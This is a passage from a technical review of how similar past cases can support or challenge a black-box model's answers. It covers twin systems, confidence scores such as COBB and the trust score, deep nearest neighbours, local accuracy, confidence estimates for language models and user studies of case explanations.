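The twin splits the case base by class and gives each class its own search agent. Each agent has its own feature weights, derived from SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. When a query arrives with the black box's answer, each agent returns its most similar case, and the user sees the most similar of these. The case serves as a supportive explanation if it belongs to the class that the black box predicted, and as a contrastive one otherwise.

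The system displays the winner's similarity as a confidence score. A high score beside a contrastive case is therefore a reason to doubt the black box, but a hurried user could easily misread it. Comparing similarities across agents also assumes that 0.9 from one agent means the same as 0.9 from another, even though each agent has its own measure.

Bayrak and Bach reasoned that the twin should support about as many answers as the black box gets right. They therefore compared the share of supported answers with the black box's accuracy, in a measure they call rigidity:

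$$\text{rigidity} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{share of answers supported}}{\text{accuracy}}\,\right|$$

Zero is the ideal score. They tested the twin with neural networks on three data sets.

| Data set | Black box's accuracy | Answers supported | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 0.24 | 10 of 21 | 0.984 |
| Use of a back-pain app | 0.58 | 48 of 69 | 0.199 |
| Wine quality | 0.77 | 1,930 of 1,950 | 0.2197 (the formula gives about 0.285) |

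Rigidity does not depend on which answers the twin supports. A twin that supported 77 per cent of the wine answers at random would get a perfect score, even though it would not help anyone find errors.

With an accuracy of 0.77 on the wine data, the network was wrong about 450 times, but the twin returned only 20 contrastive cases. Even if all 20 fell on wrong answers, about 430 wrong answers still came with a supporting case. Answers with support were right at most 78 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for all answers, so a supporting case was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Bayrak and Bach take the similar behaviour of the network and the twin as a sign of dependence between them, and leave the problem for future work.

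### When both systems learn from the same data

An independent reasoner does not copy the black box's weights, but it may still learn from the same data. If a laboratory mislabelled a batch of samples in that data, the black box learned from the wrong labels and the case base contains them. The two systems may then agree on a wrong answer, and the user will see a stored case that appears to confirm it.

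In the earlier example, the black box was right 90 per cent of the time, the case-based system was right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were assumed to be independent. Suppose instead that faults in the shared data make both systems wrong on the same 5 per cent of queries, while their overall accuracies stay the same and their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | 5 per cent of queries with shared errors |
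|---|---|---|
| How often the two systems disagree | 26% | 18% |
| How often the black box is right when they agree | 97% | 93% |
| Share of the black box's errors found among disagreements | 80% | 42% |

Agreement is now weaker evidence and, more seriously, a user who checks only the disagreements would miss more than half of the errors.

Gaps in the data are easier to notice than wrong labels, which don't change how similar the closest case looks. If the case base has nobody under 50 kg, both systems have to extrapolate for a 45 kg driver. But if the cases record body weight, the similarity score will be lower than usual, and the user can see that the closest match is heavier.

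Disagreement between the two systems is still useful even when they share data, because they use it differently. A neural network may smooth over a rare outcome that the case base keeps as a single case. Adding cases that the black box never saw, with outcomes from a different source, would make the second opinion more independent. Bayrak and Bach's design allows a separate data set, but in their tests the cases came from the black box's training data.

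### Do people dislike these explanations?

*The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) argues that designers should explain a system with similar cases only if it works by comparing neighbours, because otherwise the explanation misleads people about how the system reached its answer. It supports this with four objections, and *Case-Based Explanation* (Leake, 2022) replies to each.

Dodge's first objection is that users seem to dislike such explanations. It rests mainly on a study of perceived fairness by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They wrote stories in which a computer made a decision that went against someone, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account, and explained the decision in one of four styles:

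- **Input influence** listed each factor and how strongly it counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity** described how much a factor would have to change to alter the decision.
- **Case-based** described the most similar person in the training data.
- **Demographic** gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

In one story, Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The case-based explanation tells her about Claire, a 38-year-old customer with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the decision, including whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

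Nineteen people discussed the stories in a laboratory. One objected that a similar employee's poor performance did not mean that the person seeking promotion would also perform badly. In an online study, 325 people each saw only one explanation style, or no explanation, across 12 stories. The style made little difference, though it affected ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether the process was fair (p = 0.046).

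Another 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each explaining its decision in a different style. The style mattered more here. Participants consistently rated the case-based explanations below the sensitivity ones on whether the process was fair, whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans, whether the person deserved the outcome. They sometimes rated the case-based explanations below the other styles too.

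Leake notes that the effect appeared mainly when people could compare styles, so it may matter less for a system that uses only one. He also argues that accidents are too random for the premise of case-based reasoning to hold. Two similar drivers can easily have different records, so people were right to find Claire unconvincing. He would expect similar cases to work better for more predictable outcomes, such as property values.

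This is a good answer for a single case, but insurers set prices by the risk of an accident, which is more predictable than the accident itself. If one in ten drivers like Sarah has an accident each year, most of her closest matches would have had none, and one customer's accident would be very weak evidence about whether Sarah's price is fair. A count of accidents among several hundred similar drivers would be much stronger evidence.

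The study also has limited bearing on checking a machine's answers, because participants judged how fairly a computer had treated a fictional person, not whether its answer was correct. The researchers had also invented the explanations. Dodge also cites a 2019 study he ran with colleagues, which used the output of a real model that predicted reoffending. Participants again found the case-based style least fair, often because there were too few matching people to justify the decision.

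### Does similarity mean anything?

Dodge also objects that the distance between two cases has no fixed meaning. For the drinker in Query 2, who had 4 units, one unit more or less could change the outcome, but for someone who had 12 it would make no difference. Adding a missing feature to the records could change which case is closest. He thinks similar cases might work for chess, where the stored position captures the whole problem, but not for insurance, where the records leave out things like a driver's willingness to take risks.

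Leake accepts that these difficulties are real, but replies that researchers have found good ways to represent cases in many fields, and that a system can explain its measure of similarity to the user. If the user learns from this explanation that the system ignored a recorded feature, such as units of alcohol, they can discount the match. But the explanation can't reveal that a feature is missing from the records, so the user has to know enough about the subject to notice.

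### Is a case a justification?

An example does not prove a general claim, and Dodge argues that a similar case only describes the context of a decision. He compares it to the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly saying that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The remark describes banks but does not explain why he wanted the money or whether he was right to take it. A counterexample does not show that a classifier is unreliable, since even one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time gets some cases wrong.

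Leake agrees that a case is not a proof, but argues that it can be useful evidence. If the stored outcome is reliable and similar problems tend to have similar outcomes, a supporting case gives some assurance, on average, that the answer is right, but none about how the system reached it. A user who knows the subject can also compare the two cases and judge the answer directly. If the system is coupled, the case also reveals something about the black box's process. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues note in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* that researchers have also proposed formal models of arguing from cases as a basis for explaining automated decisions.

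In the reoffending study, 16 per cent of the test cases produced an explanation that contradicted the model's answer, because fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. The contradiction is a serious fault in an explanation meant to justify the answer, but it is useful to someone who wants to know which answers to check.

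### Access to the data and privacy

Dodge's last objection is that showing past cases requires access to the training data and permission to display it, and a designer may have neither. Nugent and Cunningham's method works with any black box, but only if someone has kept its training data. Language models such as GPT-3 learned from vast amounts of text, which is much harder to search and display than a table of patients or loans.

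Removing names may not protect the people in the records, because a combination of details such as gender, birth date and location can identify someone. Showing a similar case is riskier than showing a random sample of records, since the system picks the person most like the one in the query. Two people who drank in the same pub, for example, may well know each other. The user also learns the outcome, which could be a diagnosis or a failed breath test.

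Leake replies that other explanation methods have drawbacks too, such as revealing a company's trade secrets, and that privacy needs more research. He points to work by Montenegro and colleagues (2022) on protecting privacy in case-based explanations that use images.

He does less to answer this objection than any other, and the obvious remedies have drawbacks. Rounding a person's age and weight makes the person harder to identify but the comparison less precise. An invented case protects everyone's privacy but, like the imaginary drinker, has no real outcome. The problem is smaller when the user is a doctor or loan officer who already has permission to read the records.

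### Trusting an answer and trusting a system

Leake distinguishes four variants of case-based explanation by whether retrieval follows the black box's own reasoning (coupling, or C) and whether the system explains why the retrieved case is relevant (relevance, or R).

| Variant | Coupled to the black box | Explains the case's relevance | Suits trust in an answer | Suits trust in a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
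| $\text{CBE}_0$ | No | No | Yes | No |
| $\text{CBE}_C$ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| $\text{CBE}_R$ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\text{CBE}_{CR}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four require a subject in which similar problems have similar outcomes, and reliable cases that cover that subject well. Dodge's criticisms apply mainly to $\text{CBE}_0$. Nugent and Cunningham's system is an example of $\text{CBE}_{CR}$ because it takes its weights from the black box and describes how the differences between the cases affect the prediction.

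Leake treats all four variants as sufficient for establishing trust in an answer, but some provide better evidence than others. The wine results show that support from a coupled system can be very weak evidence for an answer. An independent search is usually better for checking an answer, and a coupled one for finding out how the black box works.

A display could combine the two. For Query 1, it could show B from an independent search, together with weights showing that the black box ignored how much the person drank. The user would then have good reason to accept this answer without trusting the system to get the next one right.

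## Tests on data: do similar cases reveal wrong answers?

A conflicting case is a useful warning only if answers that conflict with similar cases are wrong more often than answers that agree with them. Researchers can test this without users. They take problems with known outcomes, let the black box answer them, use similar cases to compute a confidence score for each answer, and check whether the worst answers received the lowest scores.

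The scores grew out of work on a narrower problem, which was how a case-based reasoner could estimate whether its own answer was right.

### Cheetham's confidence indicators

A high similarity score can be misleading if the matching case is an odd one. Cuddihy and Cheetham (1998), in *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match*, a patent assigned to General Electric, give the example of a new machine fault that closely resembles one stored case, while the cases around that one needed a different repair. The different repair is more likely to be right. Their system therefore gives every stored case its own curve for converting similarity into confidence, based on whether the cases around it share its solution. A similarity of 0.9 to a typical case can then produce more confidence than 0.95 to an odd one.

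Cheetham's later method uses several "indicators", his term for statistics about the retrieved cases. Gates and colleagues chose five for COBB. The table shows their values for the two drinkers, calculated from all three stored cases, with the nearest case's solution as the case-based reasoner's own answer.

| Indicator | Query 1 (reasoner answers "over") | Query 2 (reasoner answers "under") |
|---|---|---|
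| Similarity of the closest case with that answer | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Total similarity of the cases with that answer | 1.925 | 0.975 |
| Number of cases with that answer | 2 | 1 |
| Percentage of cases with that answer | 67% | 33% |
| Average similarity of the cases with that answer | 0.9625 | 0.975 |

The closest case is equally similar for both queries, and the average similarity is slightly higher for Query 2, even though only one of the three cases supports the answer to Query 2. The number and percentage of agreeing cases do show that this answer has less support.

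Because the best indicators vary from one subject to another, the method chooses them from data. A program called C4.5 builds a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that predicts whether a solution will be correct, and the method keeps the indicators nearest the top of the tree. It then takes three steps for each indicator:

1. It removes each stored case in turn, solves it from the remaining cases, and records the indicator's value and the size of the error.
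2. It fits a curve that gives the typical error for each value of the indicator, and simplifies the curve into straight lines.
3. It converts the typical error into confidence. An error below 5 per cent gives a confidence between 0.75 and 1, an error of 5 to 10 per cent gives one between 0.5 and 0.75, and a larger error gives one below 0.5.

The final confidence is the average of the chosen indicators' values. For example, if answers with 67 per cent agreement have typically been off by 4 per cent, that indicator contributes a value between 0.75 and 1 for Query 1.

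### Three formulas for confidence in a black box

All of this measures confidence in the case-based reasoner's answer. COBB has to turn it into confidence in the black box's answer, and it has four predictors to work with:

- the distance $d$ between the two systems' solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1
- the case-based reasoner's confidence in its own solution, $c$
- the competence of the case-based reasoner, $m$, which is the range of problems it can solve
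- the accuracy of the black box, $a$, which is the share of problems it solves to within a set tolerance.

Competence is there because training data that are too sparse for the case-based reasoner may also be too sparse for the black box.

Gates and colleagues tried three ways of combining the predictors. The naive method takes the gap between the reasoner's confidence and the distance:

$$\text{conf} = |c - d|$$

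This formula works when the case-based reasoner is confident. If $c$ is 0.9, a distance of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.8 in the black box, and a distance of 0.9 gives zero. But if $c$ is 0.1 and the distance is 0.9, the result is again 0.8, even though strong disagreement with a reasoner that has low confidence is no reason to believe the black box. Gates and colleagues noticed this flaw before the experiment and kept the formula as a simple baseline.

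Their fuzzy preference method applies Cheetham's procedure to the black box's errors. It uses $c$ and $d$ as the indicators, fits a curve for each from the training data, and averages the two resulting confidences.

The weighted average is the only one of the three that uses all four predictors:

$$\text{conf} = \frac{w_1(1-d) + w_2c + w_3m + w_4a}{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4}$$

A search that adjusted the weights step by step to improve the results settled on 3 for agreement between the solutions, 0.25 for the reasoner's confidence, 1.5 for competence and 3 for accuracy. Suppose the reasoner's confidence is 0.6, its competence is 0.7 and the black box's accuracy is 0.8. If the distance between the solutions is 0.2, the confidence is

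$$\frac{3(0.8) + 0.25(0.6) + 1.5(0.7) + 3(0.8)}{7.75} = \frac{6.0}{7.75} \approx 0.774$$

If the distance is 0.9, the first term falls from 2.4 to 0.3 and the confidence falls to 0.503.

These scores are not probabilities of being right. With the same competence and accuracy, the score stays between 0.445 and 0.865 whatever the two systems answer, so a rule that flags answers scoring below 0.4 would never flag any.

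### How well the scores ranked the answers

Gates and colleagues therefore judged the scores by how well they ordered the answers. They ranked the black box's answers from lowest to highest confidence, ranked them again from largest to smallest error, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

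The black box was a small neural network that predicted numbers. The case-based reasoner returned the solution of the closest case, using feature weights that the researchers set by hand and did not fine-tune. They used four public data sets and ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. For comparison, they also ranked the answers at random and by the case-based reasoner's confidence alone.

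| Data set | Cases | Black box's accuracy | Weighted average | Fuzzy preference | Naive method | Reasoner's confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 209 | 23.7% | Weak to moderate, best of the three | Weak to moderate | Positive but low | Almost none |
| Student grades in Portuguese | 649 | 97.6% | Weak to moderate, best of the three | Weak to moderate | Positive but low | Almost none |
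| Airfoil | 1,503 | 9.4% | Very strong | Very strong | Weak and negative | Almost none |
| SML (sensor readings from a house) | 4,137 | 70.2% | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |

The weighted average was the most reliable of the three formulas, and it worked well on the airfoil data even though the black box was nearly always wrong there. The case-based reasoner's confidence failed as a predictor by itself on three of the four data sets, although the researchers had expected it to do well. On the fourth, it did as well as the more elaborate formulas. Giving it a small weight in the average still improved the results overall.

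COBB is meant for situations where the black box is clearly better than the case-based reasoner. Gates and colleagues had planned to examine this situation, but none of the four data sets combined an accurate black box with an inaccurate reasoner.

This gap matters because the meaning of a disagreement between the systems depends on which is more accurate. Suppose a house is worth £300,000 and the most similar house sold for £302,000. If the black box estimates £360,000, the disagreement of £58,000 is almost the same as the black box's error of £60,000. If the black box instead estimates £303,000 and the most similar house sold for £350,000, the disagreement is £47,000, and nearly all of it comes from the case. Disagreement therefore measures the black box's error when the cases are close to the truth, but when the black box is much closer, it mostly measures how poor the case is, and a good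 answer can get a low score. The strong result on the airfoil data may therefore be weak evidence of how COBB would do beside an accurate black box.

### What the ranking depends on

Competence and accuracy describe a whole system, so they are the same for every answer in a test and cannot change the order of the scores. Only the reasoner's confidence and the distance between the solutions can change it, and distance has 12 times the weight of confidence. Raising the confidence from 0 to 1 improves the score by about 0.03, the same as reducing the distance by 0.083. Gates and colleagues do not discuss this effect of the weights.

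The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the distance between the black box's answer and the retrieved case's solution. An answer that exactly matches its retrieved case's solution will always rank above one that differs by more than 0.083, however little confidence the reasoner has. This implies that the lowest-ranked answers will usually come with a conflicting case. Showing a case when confidence is low, as proposed, would then mostly challenge the black box's answer and seldom give false reassurance.

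This follows from the formula and its weights; the experiment did not measure it. It would be less true in a data set where the two systems nearly always give similar numbers, because the reasoner's confidence would then influence the order more. Whether a case counts as conflicting also depends on the tolerance.

Competence would be more useful if it were measured around each query, because a shortage of cases there would be a reason to doubt that answer. An overall figure, such as 70 per cent of all problems covered, is the same for every query and so cannot show which answers to doubt.

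### Turning the bracketing pair into a number

For answers that are classes, the distance between two solutions is crude, because they either match or they don't. A bracketing pair gives a finer measure, because the distances from the query to its two cases make a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest unlike case}}{\text{distance to the nearest like case}}$$

Distance is 1 minus similarity. For Query 1, the nearest unlike case is C at 0.15 and the nearest like case is A at 0.025, so the ratio of the first distance to the second is 6. For Query 2, the nearest unlike case is C at 0.025 and the nearest like case is B at 0.075, so the ratio is one third. The nearest neighbour supports the answer when the ratio is above 1 and conflicts with it when the ratio is below 1.

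Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2005), in *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter*, tested a measure closely related to this ratio. A spam filter moves suspicious emails to a folder, which the user has to search for legitimate messages put there by mistake. The researchers wanted to label as many spam predictions as possible "confident", without giving that label to any legitimate email, so the user would have to check only the rest.

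Their similarity ratio divides the total similarity of the nearest spam emails by the total similarity of the nearest legitimate ones. Using only the nearest email of each kind, the ratio would be 1.15 for Query 1 and 0.95 for Query 2. These values are much closer together than 6 and one third because the similarities are all close to 1. They also tried four other measures based on neighbours and the scores of two standard classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM).

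The table shows the share of spam predictions that each measure could mark as confident without including any legitimate emails, across five email collections.

| Measure | Average | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the nearest legitimate emails in the list of neighbours | 51.8% | 23% |
| Similarity ratio | 49.0% | 16% |
| Similarity ratio among the closest neighbours only | 54.8% | 21% |
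| Total similarity of the spam neighbours | 53.4% | 21% |
| Average similarity of the spam neighbours | 49.8% | 20% |
| Naive Bayes score | 46.4% | 0% |
| SVM score | 63.8% | 29% |
| Confident if any of the five neighbour measures is | 79.1% | 55.4% |

No single measure worked consistently. The best threshold also varied widely. For the similarity ratio among the closest neighbours, it was 58 on one collection and 991 on another. Combining the five neighbour measures worked better, probably because each picked out some emails that the others missed.

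These figures are optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same emails used for the test. They then tried the combined measure on about 10,400 later emails from two people, updating the case base and the thresholds as new kinds of spam arrived. It marked 85 per cent of the spam predictions as confident. The monthly figures imply that the filter wrongly classed 34 legitimate emails as spam, and that ten of these errors, almost a third, were marked as confident. Marking 85 per cent of the predictions at random would have included about 29 of the 34, so the measure helped. But five of the ten emails were important, including work emails and a quotation for a hire car.

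The filter classed an email as spam only if all its nearest neighbours were spam, so the nearest neighbour supported the wrong answer in all 34 mistakes. Showing only that case would have given users no reason to doubt any of them, whereas the confidence measure, which also used more distant legitimate emails, cast doubt on 24.

### The trust score

The spam filter was a case-based reasoner, but *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to any classifier. Its trust score divides the query's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the query's distance to the predicted class. Without further refinement, the score would give the same values of 6 and one third for the two drinkers.

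The refined method removes outliers before measuring the distances. Within each class, it drops the chosen fraction of cases that are farthest from their neighbours. If a laboratory wrongly recorded a light drinker as over the limit, that case would probably be far from the other "over" cases, and the method would drop it. But it would also drop a correctly recorded case that was unusual, and it might keep a mislabelled one close to the boundary between the classes.

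Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high trust score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it disagrees. The best possible classifier can still be wrong. Suppose six in ten people who drink 5 units in 3 hours are over the limit, and the records contain nothing that separates them from the other four. The best answer for all ten is "over", which is wrong for four of them. A trust score can show that "over" is a reasonable answer, but it can't identify those four people. Jiang and colleagues state this limit explicitly.

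They tested the trust score on five small data sets with three kinds of classifier. For each possible cut-off, they measured how many answers above it were right and how many below it were wrong. The trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence, such as the probability that a neural network assigns to its answer. Gates and colleagues did not make this comparison in the COBB experiment and left it for future work.

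When the researchers trained a network for longer on images of digits, the trust score still beat the network's own confidence, but by less as the network improved. This is a discouraging sign for COBB, which is meant to be used beside a strong black box.

On larger image collections, the trust score gave little or no improvement. The networks were right on 99 per cent of handwritten digits, 95 per cent of house numbers and 94 per cent of photographs in ten classes. High accuracy can't be the whole reason, because Jiang and colleagues describe the result as essentially negative on photographs in 100 classes, where the network was right only 70 per cent of the time. They attribute the difficulty to images having many more features than the data in the small sets, and found that switching between layers of the network made little difference.

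### Neighbours inside a deep network

A ratio also doesn't measure how familiar the query is. Distances of 0.15 and 0.025 give a ratio of 6, and so do distances of 0.6 and 0.1, although the nearest stored case is four times as far away in the second pair. A black box is probably less reliable on unfamiliar queries, so a confidence score should fall when the case base contains no similar cases.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for neighbours at every layer of a neural network. A network transforms an image step by step, with early layers representing simple features such as edges and later ones representing something close to the final class. Their method works as follows:

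1. It passes the image through the network and records how each layer represents it.
2. At each layer, it finds the 75 training images with the most similar representations.
3. For each possible answer, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label.
4. It compares this count with the counts for several hundred images that it has set aside, measured against their correct labels. The share of them with at least as many dissenting neighbours is the answer's *credibility*.

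For example, an answer might have 20 dissenting neighbours. If 600 of the 750 set-aside images had at least 20, the answer's credibility would be 0.8. If the answer had 200 dissenting neighbours and only 15 of the set-aside images had at least that many, its credibility would be 0.02. The method chooses the answer with the highest credibility, and it was about as accurate as the original network.

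The researchers then gave the networks images that fit none of the available answers, such as letters for a network trained only on digits, and familiar images rotated by 45 degrees. The table compares the average credibility with the network's own confidence, which comes from the final (softmax) layer that turns its scores into probabilities.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
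|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was much lower in every row, as it should be. But averages don't show how well a threshold would separate these images from familiar ones. Credibility also varied widely on ordinary house numbers, so a strict threshold would flag many of them too. Softmax confidence on those ordinary images, by contrast, was nearly always above 80 per cent.

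The method also revealed mistakes in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked at test images where a highly credible answer contradicted the official label, and found that several of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. So when an answer conflicts with a stored outcome, the outcome may be worth checking too.

The researchers also examined an image classifier that mistook a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football for basketball. The nearest training images in the predicted class showed basketball players with a similar-looking ball in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the answer changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass. These images suggest why the network made its mistakes, but they could not have revealed that the answers were wrong, because the search considered only images with the predicted label.

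A weakness of the count in step 3 is that it uses only the neighbours' labels and ignores how far away they are. If the 75 nearest images at each layer are all far from an unfamiliar image but happen to share a label, the unfamiliar image will still get a high credibility. This evidently did not happen often in the tests, probably because the neighbours of unfamiliar images tended to have mixed labels.

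Measuring the distance to similar cases as well does not remove the difficulty. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) adjusts a language classifier's confidence using both the distances to its neighbours and their labels. Its best result was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it cut the largest gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by more than 31 per cent compared with softmax. But in finding names in text, scores that ignored the neighbours' labels were consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. According to the paper, the method might also fail on inputs too far from the training data.

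### Why neighbours may repeat what the network already knows

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) offer an explanation for the weak results on images. They compared methods that use a network's internal features to detect errors, and concluded that most of them measure how clearly an image falls on one side of the boundary between classes. Softmax confidence already contains that information, so the apparent benefit of the additional measure disappears once the two are combined.

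The black box that judged drinkers only by time would have the same problem with neighbours chosen only by time.

Shin and Kim therefore look for information that does not affect the network's confidence. Their method removes the main directions in which the internal features of images vary. It then uses the remainder to measure how far an image is from training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax confidence. An image can be typical of its class in the main directions but unusual in the remainder. The distance has to be measured to actual neighbouring images, because the remainder follows a different statistical pattern in each network and no single formula fits them all.

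*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, using only the network's final probabilities. It averages the probabilities for the correct predictions in each class, and answers "unknown" if a new output is too far from the average. This identified unreliable answers in tests on handwritten digits and on photographs in ten classes. The method takes little computation, but it can't distinguish between two very different images with the same output probabilities. It also has no past case to show the user, because it compares each new output with an average.

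### Checking the black box's record on similar cases

All the scores so far compare the answer with the outcomes of similar cases. Olsson and colleagues instead score an answer by how often the black box was right on those cases, which they call *local accuracy*. This score can be low even when every similar case had the same outcome, if the black box predicted a different one each time.

They tested it on more than 1,900 faulty steel plates with seven types of fault, using a simple statistical classifier that was right just over 70 per cent of the time. In one example, the classifier labelled a plate "other faults" with a probability of 73.4 per cent. It had been right about only one of the ten most similar plates. The five closest all had either bumps or a fault called "pastry", but the classifier had labelled them all "other faults", mostly with high probabilities. The new plate's fault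 was in fact a bump, and the similar cases showed that the classifier had repeatedly made the same mistake with confidence on plates like it.

Olsson and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often local accuracy would catch such errors. In a wider test, they scored each plate's local accuracy by its squared difference from 1 if the classifier was right about that plate, or from 0 if it was wrong. The best version had an average squared error of 0.166. Always guessing the overall accuracy of about 70 per cent would give roughly 0.2, so using the neighbours reduced the error by about a fifth, a modest gain. The test did not compare local accuracy with the classifier's own probabilities across the whole data set.

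Seven of the eight similarity measures tested did about equally well, with squared errors between 0.166 and 0.176 on the test data. The best compared the probabilities that the classifier gave to each type of fault, while an ordinary comparison of the plates' features gave 0.174. A designer who wants a measure more independent of the classifier may therefore lose little by using one. But a poor choice of measure can remove the whole benefit. The eighth measure used only the classifier's probability that the new plate had the stored plate's true fault. Its error was 0.215, about the same as always guessing the classifier's overall accuracy.

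### Language models

Local accuracy suits language models, which answer in free text, better than matching outcomes does. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" are similar questions, but the answer to one doesn't help check the answer to the other. If a model has usually been right about capital cities, though, that is some reason to believe its latest answer.

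*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models whose inner workings are not available. The method uses a set of past questions for which someone has already checked the model's answers. For a new question, it calculates statistics from the most similar past questions. A classifier trained on these statistics and the usual measures of uncertainty then predicts whether the new answer is correct.

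The paper argues that this classifier has strictly more information than one that uses the uncertainty measures alone. However, when the researchers also added the full numerical representation of each question, they saw no consistent improvement. They suggested that the classifier would need to be more complex and have more training data to benefit from this addition. A few statistics about the neighbours may be a more practical way to use the same information.

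*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also takes the model's past confidence into account. It retrieves similar tasks and calculates how often the model succeeded when it had a similar level of confidence. Suppose a model gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence. If it was about as confident on 20 similar tasks and was right on 12 of them, 60 per cent is a more realistic estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

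The paper compared this approach with the usual method of repeated questioning, using ten answers to each question. Using past tasks was at least as good at scoring right answers above wrong ones, and it was much better calibrated. When a method is well calibrated, answers given 60 per cent confidence are right about 60 per cent of the time.

Better calibration alone would not help a user decide which answers to check. If a model gives every answer a confidence score of 90 per cent but is right 60 per cent of the time, lowering every score to 60 per cent calibrates them but leaves all the answers tied. The ranking of answers matters more for finding errors, and on ranking the paper claims only to match or beat repeated questioning.

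*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses neighbouring questions to test whether a model's knowledge of a fact is secure. It asks the model related questions with known answers, and multiplies its success rate on the original question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on the original question and on each of three related ones scores 0.81. If its success rates on the related questions are 90, 80 and 10 per cent, its score falls to about 0.37, which suggests that the model may have memorised an isolated answer. But the formula requires the correct answer to the original question, so it cannot directly check a new answer.

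A record of past performance requires someone to grade the past answers, and if the provider replaces the model, the record describes the old one. The record may also be misleading for an unfamiliar kind of task. If a model has answered thousands of arithmetic questions and none about tax law, the closest matches for a tax question may be sums that involve percentages. The model's excellent record on those sums would then produce high confidence in an answer that depends on knowing the law.

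## Experiments that ask people to rate case explanations

Tests on data can measure how often a conflicting case accompanies a wrong answer, but not how people react to seeing that case. The simplest way to study their reaction is to show them an answer with an explanation and ask them to rate the explanation, for example from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is.

In 2021, Gates and Leake surveyed 16 projects on explaining case-based systems. Only five had tested their explanations on people, and one of those relied on two experts. In all five, the system being explained was itself a case-based reasoner, so the results are better evidence of how people receive a past case than of how they would use one to check a black box.

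### Cases against rules

The first of the five, according to the survey, was *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003). Their system predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit from details such as the length of the pub visit and the number of drinks. The 37 participants saw predictions with a similar past case, with a rule, or with no explanation, and rated how convincing each prediction was. They rated predictions with a case as significantly more convincing than those with a rule.

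This supports the old intuition that people naturally treat a past case as a reason to believe something, but it doesn't show that a case is better evidence. Suppose a rule says that anyone who drinks more than 5 units in 3 hours is over the limit, and it held for 60 of the 65 people on file who drank that much. Those records are much stronger evidence than one drinker's blood test, but people may still find the single drinker more convincing. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) found that examples could persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong.

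Doyle and Cunningham then took case explanations into a hospital. Their system advised on whether to admit or discharge infants with bronchiolitis, and doctors at the Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, used it during the bronchiolitis season, as Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, records. Each recommendation came with three things:

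- a past patient, whom the system chose with the expert-drawn utility curves
- a text saying which features of that patient supported the recommendation and which counted against it
- an estimate of the system's confidence.

Doyle and Cunningham (2006) concluded in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* that this kind of explanation made the system more useful to practitioners. They evaluated the explanation as a whole, so their conclusion does not show how much the past patient contributed.

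### When people found a counterexample useful

The journal version, by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh (2006), covered three domains: bronchiolitis, an e-clinic and blood alcohol. In one part, 106 domain experts rated their confidence in the system and judged whether the past case was appropriate. In another, 14 experts judged whether the nearest neighbour or the case chosen using utility curves explained the decision better.

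*Cases are King* (Gates and colleagues, 2023) reports that people found past cases useful in all three domains, but preferred the case chosen using the curves to the nearest neighbour only for bronchiolitis. Doyle and colleagues suggested that this was because bronchiolitis is more complex. More alcohol obviously makes "over" more likely, but the effect of an infant's age or oxygen level is less obvious, so a case chosen for its direction may help more. Poor curves could also explain the lack of preference in the other domains, as Cummins and Bridge suspected in their own test on blood-alcohol data.

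Doyle and colleagues also tested adding a counterexample, a past case with the opposite outcome. The counterexample made little difference overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

That result is somewhat encouraging for a display meant to challenge bad answers, but people who thought a recommendation was wrong already had doubts, and the counterexample gave them a case to support their view. To catch errors, the display must also raise doubts in someone who believes a wrong answer. For example, a counterexample would be most valuable to a doctor who is about to send a child home on a mistaken recommendation and has no objection to it, but people in this study found counterexamples least useful when they had no objection.

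### Notes of caution

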